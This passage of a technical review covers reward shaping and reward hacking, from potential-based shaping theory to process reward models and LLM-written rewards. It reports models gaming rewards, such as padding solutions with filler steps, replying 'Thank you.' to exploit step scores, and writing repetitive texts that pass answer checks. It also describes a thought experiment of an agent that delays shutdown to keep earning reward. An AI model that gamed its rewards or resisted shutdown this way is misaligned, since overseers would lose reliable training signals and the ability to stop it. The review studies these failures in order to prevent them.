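Potential-based shaping would require the same bonus value for all four actions. ADOPS lets this value differ between actions, so a bonus can add to the advantage of a good action. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions. The converse proved by Ng and colleagues does not rule this out, because ADOPS uses estimates of value in the task at hand.

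The table also shows why the proof needs an assumption about the learner. C is the best action for the task, but D has the highest corrected sum, so the agent will move towards D at first. If it comes to always choose D, the state is worth 11 + 6 = 17, and ADOPS raises C to 17 as well, so the two actions tie. If the agent still chooses C occasionally, the average task value is slightly above 11, so D is below average for the task and ADOPS reduces it to ε less than C.

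The proof therefore assumes that the learner never settles on a policy like "always D", which loses as soon as the agent mixes in a better action. In theory, a learner that explores a little should satisfy this assumption. In practice, it has to detect a difference of ε between two estimates, and the errors in those estimates could easily be larger than ε.

### Results on *Montezuma's Revenge*

The experiments compared RND alone with three versions of ADOPS, using 20 runs for each. One version applied the full correction from the start. Another, called ADOPES, phased the correction in during training because early value estimates are unreliable. The third was ADOPES with the bonus halved.

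All three versions scored significantly more than PIES and the repayment methods. Only ADOPES was significantly better than RND alone (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence given the number of comparisons and the single game. ADOPES with the halved bonus learned fastest, which suggests the usual RND bonus is too large for this game. That would also explain why PIES did well early on, while it was reducing the bonus. ADOPES reaches the full correction only at the end of training, so the proof does not cover most of the agent's learning.

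### Replay buffers, learned critics and normalisation

The proofs in this field describe the agent's task, but the agent's learning software can violate the conditions they depend on. Bahrpeyma examines several ways this happens.

Many algorithms, including DQN, keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the potential changes, the shaping rewards in the buffer come from old versions of it. The software can handle this in different ways:

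- It can store both potentials with each step. The rewards stay as the agent received them, and the result of Devlin and Kudenko still applies to the original sequence of steps. But each batch mixes rewards from many versions of the potential, so the critic's target keeps moving.
- It can recompute both potentials with the current version. At any moment this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but each update of the potential gives the learner a new problem.
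- It can recompute the potential on arrival and keep the old one for departure. The terms then no longer cancel, and no guarantee applies.

The last of these can create a positive reward cycle. Suppose the potential of every non-terminal cell in the corridor has risen from 0 to 10 since the agent collected its experience. With γ = 0.9, every stored move between those cells would earn 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Pacing forever would be worth 90, while entering the goal from cell 2 would still be worth 10.

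Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the replay buffer each time, which loses some of the stored experience. The review found no controlled comparison of these options. PPO has no replay buffer, so it avoids the problem of old rewards, but a changing potential still shifts the values its critic has to learn.

Learned critics weaken the guarantees further. The theorem about changing potentials guarantees that the optimal policy stays optimal, but not that a neural network will find it. If the potential comes from the agent's own estimates, as in the bootstrapped shaping of Adamczyk and colleagues, the critic also helps produce the rewards it learns from. ADOPS depends on critics even more directly, because a wrong estimate can make it raise a bonus it should lower.

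Software commonly normalises rewards by dividing them by a running measure of their size. A constant divisor would be harmless because it scales every return equally, but a changing divisor can stop a later deduction from cancelling an earlier bonus. If the software divides the bonuses by 1 early in an episode and the deduction by 2 at the end, the agent loses only half of what it should. Bahrpeyma recommends monitoring the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and normalising them separately where that makes sense. Separate normalisation alone would not restore the cancellation, because the shaping reward's divisor could still change between a bonus and its deduction.

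## Rewarding means as if they were ends

In the cases so far, the designer knew which reward defined the task and which was meant to help. People can also add a shaping reward without noticing, when they state what they want and mix in their beliefs about how to get it. Suppose someone chooses vegetables over ice cream. They may prefer the taste, or they may dislike vegetables and eat them to stay healthy. An assistant that assumes they prefer the taste will keep cooking vegetables, when they might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

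Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to separate terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. They show that in some environments, a slight error in treating instrumental goals as terminal makes the worst possible policy look like the best. The error is easy to overlook because a small reward for the means might seem only to make an agent work the way a person does.

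### A small mistake in three states

The example has three states: a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal, with rewards of 0, −1 and M respectively. Each time the agent tries to leave the common state, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. It can then move to the terminal goal, and from there it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent's score is its average reward per step.

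Let M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A round trip then takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is about 1.12 per step, the highest possible average. The lowest is −1, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

Without discounting, a state's value is how much more total reward the agent can expect from starting there instead of in the common state. At the terminal goal, the agent receives a reward of 20 and returns to the common state one step later. The average reward per step is 1.12, so the terminal goal has a value of 20 − 1.12 = 18.88. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states, −1, but it is one step before the terminal goal, so its value is 18.88 − 1 − 1.12 = 16.76, which is nearly the highest.

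A proxy is a reward function that stands in for the true reward, which here is the task reward r. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*.

The table shows what the agent earns under such a proxy for the round trip and for staying at the instrumental goal.

| β | Proxy reward at instrumental goal | Proxy reward at terminal goal | Average for round trip | Average for staying |
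|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |

When β is above about 0.126, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever. An agent that does this earns an average true reward of −1, less than it would earn by never leaving the common state. More training or exploration would not help, because the proxy has changed which policy is optimal.

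With a reward of 1,000 at the terminal goal and an average wait of 100 steps, a β of about 0.011 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however slight the conflation, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. In their proof, M > 9/β² and ε < β/3 are sufficient.

### What makes an environment sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that lead to this result. The agent cannot visit the high-reward states often, and it can visit at least one state with high value but low reward as often as it likes.

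The result depends heavily on the long wait. If every attempt to leave the common state succeeded, the round trip would take 3 steps and, with M = 20, the values would be 0, 6.33 and 13.67. Even an agent whose reward was the value function itself would average 6.67 by going round and 6.33 by staying, so it would follow the optimal policy at any degree of conflation. A large M cannot substitute for the wait, because with ε = 1/15 the critical β never falls below about 0.07, however large the terminal reward is.

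Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents were trained to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high when the agent was on the ladder, which it could use again and again, while completing the level would have ended the game.

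They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts might favour these short successes. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the best policy under the proxy could be to repeat the first exercise indefinitely. Their last example is an agent that people want to shut down. If it earns reward for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep taking them.

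The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too narrow for real learned rewards. The ladder fits their account well, but the therapist and the shutdown case are thought experiments.

### How a learned reward picks up the error

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices because writing one by hand is hard. In a standard method, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, a person chooses between two short clips of behaviour. Designers assume that the person tends to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and they search for the reward function that best explains the choices.

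But people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the last state to the rewards before it. Suppose both clips start in state s and last one step, one ending in state x and the other in state y. The person then compares

r(s) + V*(x) with r(s) + V*(y),

while the method assumes that the person is comparing

r(s) + r(x) with r(s) + r(y).

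The reward of the starting state cancels in both cases. The person's choices depend on V*(x) − V*(y), and the method fits r(x) − r(y) to this difference. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals V* plus a constant, which is the complete conflation in the last row of the table. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value from them.

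The result assumes an idealised person who knows V* exactly. It also needs an unrealistic amount of data, because this person would choose the common state over the instrumental goal only about once in 19 million comparisons. But the basic confusion does not depend on these assumptions. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that people often give feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one, even when the learner treats that feedback as immediate reward.

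### The same values, paid as differences

An agent can receive V* as a reward in a harmless way. Suppose first that the designer adds a plain bonus of k × V*(s′) for arriving in state s′. Over a run, the bonuses add up to

k[V*(s₁) + γV*(s₂) + γ²V*(s₃) + …].

The shaping rewards don't cancel, so their total is largest for an agent that stays among promising states. In the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 8.1, 9 and 10 before the goal and 0 at the goal. From cell 2, stepping back to cell 1 and returning earns k(9 + 0.9 × 10) = 18k. Repeating this forever is worth 18k/(1 − 0.81), or about 94.7k, while entering the goal is worth 10. Pacing between the two cells becomes optimal when k is above about 0.106.

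Adding γV*(s′) − V*(s) instead is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the undiscounted three-state example, the differences V*(s′) − V*(s) add up to V*(s_T) − V*(s₀) over T steps. That total is never more than 18.88, so the average per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. The plain bonus, by contrast, adds 16.76k per step for staying at the instrumental goal and only 2.10k for the round trip.

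With V* as the potential, the shaped reward for an action is on average Q*(s,a) − V*(s), the action's advantage. As in the corridor, it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Marklund and colleagues contrast their result with that of Knox and colleagues (2024), who noted that using the advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. An error that makes the approximation slightly positive around a loop creates a positive reward cycle.

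A designer who knew that a learned reward was purely V* could avoid the problem by taking differences. There is no such simple repair when the learned reward mixes reward and value in unknown proportions.

### When a proxy can do no harm

Conflation is one way for a reward to be wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a wrong reward of any kind is safe. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under one reward function and J₂ its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

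J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, so improving the policy according to the proxy can never make it worse according to the true reward.

One example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot cleans each room either fully or not at all, because cleaning one more rewarded room always makes up for neglecting the kitchen.

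The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when the set contains every stochastic policy, unless the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a return is linear in visit counts. Let N(s,a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

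J = sum over all s and a of R(s,a) × N(s,a).

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. The return depends only on how far the point lies in that direction. Now take two reward functions whose directions differ by an angle θ, and write u₁ and u₂ for the arrows of length 1 that point in those directions. A small step along u₁ − u₂ changes the first return in proportion to 1 − cos θ, which is positive, and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1, which is negative. So the step improves the policy under one reward function and worsens it under the other. The argument works for any angle above zero, provided that the policy set has room for a small step in every direction. (Only directions in which visit counts can actually vary matter.)

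Skalse and colleagues showed that the same result holds even for the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best return, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still have room for such a step.

### What survives for smaller sets of policies

In a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite task, small steps between policies are impossible. Skalse and colleagues showed that for every reward function on such a set, there is another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually rotates a reward function until it reverses its ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the rotated function ranks the two policies equally, which does not count as disagreeing with the original.

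*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a reward function can only rank one policy above the other or treat them as equal. Two non-trivial reward functions therefore rank the two policies either in the same order or in opposite orders.

The definition of unhackability can be useful even for a very small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to a set that contains only a trusted reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy. Unhackability here means only that the two reward functions do not rank these policies in opposite orders. It guarantees nothing about the policies a learner passes through during training.

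Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a policy that is excellent for the task but scores badly under the proxy, even though a learner is unlikely to find it. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way. The definition also doesn't measure how much true reward is lost when the proxy and the true reward disagree, so a tiny error and a disastrous one both make a proxy hackable.

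A looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), requires only that the proxy and the true reward correlate positively on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition. But correlation alone offers little protection. In the three-state example with β = 0.15, the correlation is 0.98 for an agent that randomly chooses whether to move or stay, yet maximizing the proxy produces the worst policy for the task.

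### Why potential-based shaping passes the strict test

Potential-based shaping satisfies the strict definition even over all stochastic policies. It changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the shaped reward is equivalent to the task reward, which is the exception in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. The amount depends on the start, but a policy does not choose where it starts. Geometrically, the added reward points in a direction in which visit counts never vary.

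*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this is unavoidable for any shaping reward that must preserve the optimal policies under every task reward. One possible task reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They must all stay optimal after shaping, so the shaping reward must give them all the same return. Adding the same amount to every policy's return also preserves the full ranking of policies under any other task reward.

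This protection covers only errors in the potential. If the task reward already rewards means as if they were ends, potential-based shaping preserves that mistake.

### Why true return can rise and then fall

A hackable proxy may still be useful for a while. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied cases where optimising a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good once it becomes a target.

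Geometry can explain why optimizing a proxy reward may raise the true return at first and lower it later. The visit counts of all policies form a convex shape with flat sides, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. Suppose a learner starts inside the shape and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's. When the learner reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

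The three-state example shows the whole process. Here each policy is a point that gives the share of time spent in each state, and the possible points form a flat triangle, because no policy can spend more than 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal. With β = 0.15, the directions of the proxy and the true reward are only about 7° apart. An agent that starts by choosing between moving and staying at random follows this path:

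| Policy | Proxy average | True average | Proxy gain per unit of distance to the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move or stay at random | 0.70 | 0.55 | 15.56 |
| Always leave the instrumental goal, usually try to leave the common state | 1.11 | 0.98 | 8.78 |
| Always move | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.31 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1.66 | −1 | none |

The agent reaches the best policy for the task, then keeps learning until it reaches the worst. A weaker learner that stopped at the third row would do better, so the same limits that let a heuristic mislead a search can protect an agent when shaping changes which policy is optimal.

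To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, decision trees and random MDPs. For each, they drew a random true reward and made proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of a second random reward. They then computed policies for each proxy, ranging from nearly random to optimal. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. That figure depends on how they generated the tasks and rewards, so it does not estimate the risk for a carefully designed proxy. The drops were less severe for agents that discounted the future heavily.

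### A rule for stopping

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop, for a designer who can say that the true reward's direction is at most θ away from the proxy's. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it cannot lower the true return as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. The proxy gain per unit of distance is L × cos φ, where L is the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. The rule is therefore to stop when the gain per unit of distance falls below

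L × sin θ.

In the table, L is 15.56. With θ = 7°, the threshold is about 1.9, so the agent takes the first two steps and stops at "always move", the best policy for the task. If the designer wrongly believed that θ was at most 1°, the threshold would be 0.27 and the agent would go on to the worst policy. With a cautious bound of 40°, the threshold would be 10 and the agent would stop one step too early, with a true average of 0.98.

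The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but stopping early also lost true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in random MDPs to 44% in the cliff-walking tasks, because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could fall. The rule also requires a reliable bound on θ and visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large tasks. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers could estimate the angle directly if they have a way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement, even if it is impractical to use throughout training.

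## Language models that are trained on step rewards or write rewards

A language model learning to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning usually receives one reward, for the final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as an MDP. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action appends the next piece of text, so the transitions are deterministic. The discount factor is usually 1, since every answer has a finite length.

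This reward is as sparse as the one in the corridor. If a thirty-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the reward does not show where the reasoning went wrong. A process reward model, which is a second neural network, scores every step, so it can show where the errors are. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score that estimates whether its answer is right. If the correct answer is already known, neither model is needed, because a simple program can compare the solution's answer with it. Researchers call the result a verifiable reward.

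Process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on 1,024 attempts by a language model at each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. A single attempt was right 42.4% of the time, a majority vote 57.4%, and the solution with the best step scores 62.6%. Training the language model on the same scores is riskier, because it can change what it writes to raise them.

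### What a step's score measures

Human annotators can label the steps, but this is expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) produced the labels automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had a language model finish a sample solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer.

If each of the eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the step is labeled "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 57% for p = 0.1 and 94% for p = 0.3. The label therefore shows whether a solver could still reach the answer from this point, not whether the step contributed anything. An empty remark added to a promising solution leaves p about the same, so it should get about the same score as the step before it.

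Such a score is closer to the value of a state than to a reward. Adding up the scores is the mistake that Marklund and colleagues described, because it rewards the model repeatedly for being in a promising position.

### How a sum of scores pays for padding

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps, each scored 0.9, and earns 1 for the correct answer, for a total of 3 × 0.9 + 1 = 3.7. Another solution has ten filler steps, each scored 0.8, and ends in a wrong answer, but totals 8. Even five filler steps would beat the correct solution, with a total of 4.

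No state repeats, because the text only gets longer, but another filler step earns more reward, just as another lap on the bicycle does. This reward changes the optimal policy, which is now to keep writing until the length limit.

Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO. They gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. The model learned to write a large number of very short steps. One solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, then continued with single words and an emoji, and had a return of 146.

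The process reward model rated the late steps in that solution as poor, with scores of only 0.12 to 0.20. Each step still increased the total reward, because the scores were positive and were added together.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from every step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then get no reward and poor steps get a negative one, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its total reward. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The intermediate scores cancel, so the whole solution receives only the score of its first step plus the reward for the answer.

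The table gives the accuracy on MATH when the model always chose its most likely next word.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Answer and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Answer and summed step scores | 11.2% (after one pass through the data) |
| Answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
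| Answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already establishes. Summing the step scores did great damage, and even the repaired scores added less than one point. Gao and colleagues also found small gains from the repaired scores on five other models, except on one measure. Penalising length or averaging over it, as others had tried before, could still favour repetition over a correct solution.

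Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the signs reversed. It is the action-dependent form of Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, with Φ(s,a) equal to minus the score. This form raises the value of every step by the step's own score, and Gao and colleagues did not correct for this when the model chose its steps. Suppose the model can continue with a conventional step that scores 0.9 and leads to the right answer half the time, or with an unusual one that scores 0.3 and leads there 60% of the time. With a weight of 5 on the answer, the conventional step has a value of 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and the unusual one 0.3 + 3 = 3.3, so Delta favors the step that is less likely to lead to the right answer. Delta removes the reward for length but can still change which solution is best.

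### Judging a solution by its worst step

Researchers who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions usually rate each solution by its lowest step score, since one false step ruins a proof. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues started from this practice and proposed training on the same quantity, a method they called min-form credit assignment. A step's return is the lowest score from that step onwards, but steps after the worst one get a return of zero.

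In practice they leave the training program as it is and change the scores. Each score rᵢ becomes

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(−rⱼ/T) over all steps j),

and the program adds up the results as before. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum. For ten filler steps at 0.8, each weight is 1/10 and the total is 0.8, however many steps there are.

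In one of their training examples, the model had to rotate a complex number. It wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of working, and made its first mistake in the fifth of these nine steps. Ordinary summation gave the first three steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the fifth step −1.07. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and working less likely, until the model only plans and never solves anything. With the changed scores (and T = 1), every step had a negative return, starting at −0.14 and reaching its lowest value, −0.32, at the first mistake. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly describes how a few high-scoring steps can make up for an incorrect one under summation.

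The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The min-form runs stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

| Reward in training | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
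| Step scores only, min-form | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The second column omits AMC23, a benchmark on which the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the other two 60%. Almost all of the mixed reward's lead on this model comes from that one test. On two other base models, it still led the answer reward by about 3.5 points without AMC23. The figures come from the best saved version of each model, which probably inflates all of them. The step scores also let the model reach the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

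Min-form credit did not remove the problem. When trained on step scores alone, the model began to exploit them around training step 270, when the step rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This happened in every such experiment. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. A process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if it is the whole answer.

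Using the minimum step score instead of the sum makes this worse in one way, because it favors short responses. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. A response consisting only of "Thank you." with a score of 0.95 therefore beats a correct proof whose steps each score 0.9.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues recommend mixing in some verifiable rewards, and a run with answers for a tenth of the problems was as stable as one with answers for all of them. But in another run, where they doubled the step rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive texts that the answer check accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such texts a reward of zero helped little, because the model produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

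### What score differences leave over

Potential-based shaping would instead add the change in potential at each step. The potential of an unfinished solution can be the score of its latest step, with a potential of 0 before the first step and after the last. The added rewards are then 0.9, 0 and −0.9 in the three-step solution, and 0.8, eight zeros and −0.8 in the filler solution. Both sets sum to zero, so the two solutions' total rewards differ only in the reward for the answer, 1 versus 0.

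This table compares the rules on three pieces of text. It leaves out the reward for the answer, which would add 1 to the first column, and uses a Clip threshold of 0.85.

| Rule | Correct, three steps at 0.9 | Wrong, ten steps at 0.8 | "Thank you.", one step at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 8 | 0.95 |
| Clip | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Min-form | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Potential-based | 0 | 0 | 0 |

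The zeros in the last row follow from the theorem of Ng and colleagues. They also mean that potential-based step scores can only help the model learn from the answer reward, not replace it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues wanted their step scores to replace it.

Even that help may be small. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all current methods for language models adjust each step by the total reward that followed it in the same run. After any step, the remaining score differences add up to minus the score of that step, whatever the model writes next. The total that follows is therefore the answer reward minus a number that the earlier text determines. Subtracting such a number, called a baseline, can make the updates less noisy but does not change their average direction. A learner that updates from the estimated value of the next state could use the differences sooner, but Yang and colleagues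 found such methods largely unexplored for language models.

### Before and after a tool call

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference of this kind to train models that answer questions about images. These models can write code, for instance to enlarge part of an image, and then reason about the result. A crop can correct a wrong answer, leave the answer unchanged, or make a right answer wrong.

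To tell these cases apart, they interrupt the model twice for a short answer, once before the tool call and once after it has considered the result. A program marks each answer 1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none. The reward for the call is the second mark minus the first. A call that corrects a wrong answer earns 2, and one that leaves the mark unchanged earns 0.

A model that writes its answer into its reasoning early improves both marks, so the difference between them stays the same and the model gains no reward. If the reward were the sum of the two marks, the model would be rewarded twice. In training, a version that used the sum improved fastest at first, then fell behind a model that had no reward for tool calls. The sum version's final average on five benchmarks was 67.5%, compared with 72.0% for the version that used the difference. The difference version also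 wrote shorter responses as training went on, which Feng and colleagues attribute to fewer unnecessary tool calls.

They point out that the reward is a difference of potentials, where the potential is the mark the model would get if it had to answer now, and they cite the policy invariance theorem in support. But they call this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", partly because the training method rescales the rewards within each group of attempts and because the forced answer only approximates the value of the state.

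A further gap is that the model receives only the middle part of the sum. Compare a model that is right before and after the call with one that is wrong before and right after:

| | Reaching the first mark | Tool call | End of the answer | Full total | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

With all three terms, the two would earn the same reward, but with only the tool call's term, a model earns more by starting with a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues also set this reward to zero when the difference is negative, and penalise misleading calls through the reward for the final answer. They limit the incentive to start with a wrong answer by giving the difference a weight of only 0.15, against 1 for the final answer. The shorter responses suggest that the model did not learn to start with wrong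 answers.

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The evidence from larger training runs is mostly discouraging. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and relied on verifiable rewards, though this was before the min-form repair. Gao and colleagues mention two families of specialised maths models whose developers used learned reward models in training, but without a detailed analysis of how much they added.

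### Reward functions written by a language model

Language models can also write the rewards for a different agent. A designer describes the task in words, the language model writes a short program that computes a shaping reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trains on that reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the rewards and PPO as the learner.

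The programs were not potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. One of them, written for a larger version of DoorKey, gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves forward in two of every three steps and turns in the third collects a total bonus of about 0.02 × 2/3 × 100 = 1.33 over a long episode, while the task reward is at most 1. The agent receives the task reward only when it reaches the goal at the end of a long route, and that reward shrinks with every step.

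Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was getting the game's interface wrong, for example by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

They then tried to have the language model correct its own work. After a trial run of 500 episodes, a program checked the results and sent the language model a report, for up to three rounds. If the agent had a high shaped return but rarely succeeded, the report included a warning about reward hacking. If the return and success rate were both low, it included a warning that the shaping was too weak.

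The table shows the average success rate at the end of training over 10 runs.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After corrections | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no shaping. The same was often true in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with the straight-line potential. On DoorKey, the first attempts varied greatly from run to run. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward programs and five random seeds, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation. A designer who tries only one program from a language model may therefore get an excellent reward or a useless one.

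The large gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor are partly due to better instructions, because the correction prompt listed common mistakes and the first prompt did not. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, in which the first prompt included the same list and a full description of the interface. They also added two stronger language models.

| Author of the reward | Task | First attempt | After corrections |
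|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With ten runs each and results this variable, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The errors about the interface disappeared, so they had come from an incomplete description of the task.

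The automatic warnings were also unreliable. In a small test with three runs, KeyCorridor agents reached 100% success without the warning about reward hacking, compared with 71% with it. A high shaped return with little success can mean that the optimum has changed, but it can also mean that the agent has learned to fetch the key and is still looking for the goal.

On two robot tasks, running and hopping, the same warning appeared in every round. These tasks don't define success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, and the language model kept removing parts of the reward that worked. On the hopping task, the corrected rewards led to a return of 525, compared with 882 for the task's own reward over the same number of episodes.

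### Potentials from a vision-language model

Having the model supply a potential instead of a reward is safer, because its mistakes then cannot change the optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a framework for this, but its pilot experiment ran without any shaping, so it does not test the idea. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tests it on simulated robot arms.

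Their method needs only a sentence that describes the goal. It runs alongside the agent's training as follows:

1. Take pairs of images at random from what the agent has seen so far.
2. Ask a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, which of the two is closer to the goal.
3. Train a small network to give a higher number to the preferred image.
4. Squeeze that number into the range from 0 to 0.9 and use it as the potential, with 0 at the end of an episode.
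5. Recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience with the new potential, and continue training the agent.

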